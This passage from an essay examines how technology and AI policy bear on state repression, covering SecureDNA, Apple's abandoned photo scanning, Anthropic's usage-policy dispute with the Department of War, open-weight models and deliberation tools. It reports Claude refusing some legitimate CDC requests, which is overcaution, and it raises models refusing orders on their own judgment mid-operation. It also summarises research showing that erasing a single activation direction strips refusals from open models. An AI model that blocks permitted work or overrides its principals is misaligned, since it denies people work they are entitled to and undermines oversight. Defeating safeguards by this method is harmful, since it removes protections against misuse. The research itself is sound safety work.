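A third approach is to build systems that reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. Bostrom calls this "structured transparency", and imagines a surveillance system that would work only if several independent parties gave permission. SecureDNA, a free service for companies that make DNA to order, already does something similar on a small scale. It checks each order against a database of dangerous sequences, using cryptography so that the service can't read the order and the customer can't read the database. In a 2024 paper, its developers reported using it to screen 67 million base pairs of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China.

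The protection depends on what the list contains. In August 2021, Apple announced a related system that would have checked photographs on iPhones against known images of child abuse before the photographs were uploaded to its servers. The company would have learned nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. Critics pointed out that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, such as protest posters, without users knowing. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Screening DNA orders for pathogens is safer because the orders don't contain political speech.

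### Company rules and models that refuse

AI companies can also restrict what customers do with their models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three safeguards in the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and has customers agree to a usage policy.

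Developers can train AI models to refuse to help suppress dissent. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This is an attempt to restore the check on rulers that would be lost if machines replaced soldiers and police. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

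There is little evidence on how often such refusals stop repression. The users who had ChatGPT debug code for a monitoring tool got at least some help, since a request to fix a few lines of code may not show what the program is for. Refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A company that can adjust a model for a public health agency could choose to do the same for a police force.

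### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company's rules hold when the customer is a powerful government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

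The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. If an official had broken the rules, the company would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

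In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why a promise to obey the law was not enough. The government legally buys records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that such mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

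Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei said the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

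Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology on the afternoon of the deadline, but gave some agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

The government reasonably objected to a company setting conditions on lawful military operations. It said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier of essential AI may keep control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president, but they do not elect Anthropic's chief executive. This is a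 good reason to let the department choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

The department had a replacement within a day, when OpenAI announced an agreement on 28 February. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), critics soon noticed that the agreement's restriction on surveillance covered only "private information", which left out data bought from brokers. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance that explicitly included purchased data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", in a message quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

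The new wording in OpenAI's contract forbids "deliberate" tracking and says the system shall not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance. A lawyer could argue that gathering information about Americans during a foreign investigation is neither deliberate nor intentional. Still, the contract gained a restriction on purchased data within two days, which probably wouldn't have happened so quickly if Anthropic's refusal hadn't made the subject front-page news.

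By May the department had many more companies to choose from. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) lists eight that had agreed to put their technology on the department's classified networks, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and complains that the department had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in their contracts. Google's agreement reportedly allowed use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

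Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. Lin cited evidence that officials didn't fear sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his negotiator had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later began working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

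On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, in a passage quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

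On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco did not require the department to keep using Claude, and a government lawyer said the department meant to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

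Anthropic therefore held to its refusal, but the government still had access to capable AI. Katsas's worry also points to a conflict that better contracts won't resolve. Anthropic's constitution calls for a model that refuses an illegitimate order without asking the company first, but a military commander would not want to discover in the middle of an operation that a model can do this.

Suppliers who want to prevent a particular use also face a coordination problem. If a government has five possible suppliers and each has an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. In reality, their decisions affect one another. Punishing the first company that refuses makes the others expect worse consequences if they refuse, and protesters are deterred in the same way. Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according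 to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Staff of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, supporting the company more readily than their employers did in their contracts. Congress could also make refusal safer. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill in July included a ban on designating a domestic company a supply chain risk because it had declined contract terms. Such a law would protect a company that refuses, but the government could still buy from one that accepts unless another law banned the surveillance itself.

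### Models that nobody can take back

DW notes that one of the department's new suppliers, Reflection, makes open-source AI. No developer can withdraw a model once others have downloaded its weights. A licence may forbid using the model to track dissidents, but the developer cannot see whether a foreign police force is doing so.

Trained refusals don't help much here either. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that each one's refusals depended largely on a single pattern in its internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and its other abilities changed little. Developers may make newer models more resistant, but a government that has the weights can keep trying to remove their refusals in private for as long as it likes.

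The same property protects dissidents, because a group that runs an open model on its own computer can translate leaflets or summarise a new law without leaving a record with any company. Restricting open models would therefore take a tool from police forces that can't build their own, but it would also push activists towards hosted services whose records those police might obtain. Large states could train a replacement, so the restriction would affect small states and citizens most.

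### AI that helps people agree and act

AI can also make coordination easier. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the group would support, the members ranked and criticised them, and the AI revised the top-ranked one. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the views within groups tended to move closer together.

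That is a modest advantage, though software, unlike mediators, can serve thousands of groups at once. The researchers measured whether people liked a statement and agreed with one another, but did not ask them to act on it. The system helps people agree on a response to a mistake, but a government could still ignore that response.

Larger consultations often use Polis, a program in which people propose short statements and vote on each other's. It groups participants who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. In early 2025 about 7,890 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to discuss the region's future. They cast more than a million votes on roughly 4,000 proposals, and Google's AI tools helped summarise the results. More than 80 percent of voters agreed on 2,370 of the proposals. Publishing such results can create common knowledge of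 what residents want.

The votes could also be used to identify a town's dissenters. Thirty yes-or-no questions can be answered in more than a billion ways, so even an anonymous record may be unique to one person. Real answers follow patterns, which makes them less distinctive, but an official who knew how somebody had voted on a few questions might still find that person's record and see their other votes. The organisers can reduce this risk by publishing only totals and deleting individual records, but participants have to trust them to do it.

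Tools for organising would create a more valuable target. A service could let people privately enter their thresholds for joining a protest. It would look for the largest n such that at least n people would join if n − 1 others did, and tell those people only if the crowd was large enough. In Granovetter's second crowd, where a single changed threshold stopped the riot at one person, all 100 people would join if each knew that the other 99 would. The service would tell them this, so nobody would have to go first.

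The sign-up service's database would also list everyone willing to protest, with the most committed at the top. Cryptography could keep the entries unreadable until enough people had signed up, much as SecureDNA hides customers' orders, but it could not verify that those people were real. Police with a few thousand convincing AI personas could fill the list with fake promises, wait for the service to announce a crowd of 5,000, and photograph the 40 people who came.
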